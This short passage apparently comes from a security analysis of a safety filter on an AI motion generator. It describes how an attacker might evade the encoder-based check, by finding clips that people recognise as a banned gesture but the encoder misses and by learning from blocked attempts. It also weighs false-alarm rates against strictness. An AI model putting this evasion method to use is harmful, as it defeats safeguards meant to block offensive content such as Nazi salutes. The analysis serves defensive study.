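The attacker could instead look for a clip that people recognise as the gesture but the encoder doesn't. TMR has trouble with fine distinctions, so such clips may exist. The attacker also learns from a blocked clip that the prompt came close, although a score would give more guidance.

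False alarms limit how strict the check can be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requested clips are harmful, and the check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would stop 90 harmful clips and 495 safe ones. An operator might accept that many false alarms to block Nazi salutes, but probably not to block punches, which are ordinary in a boxing game.
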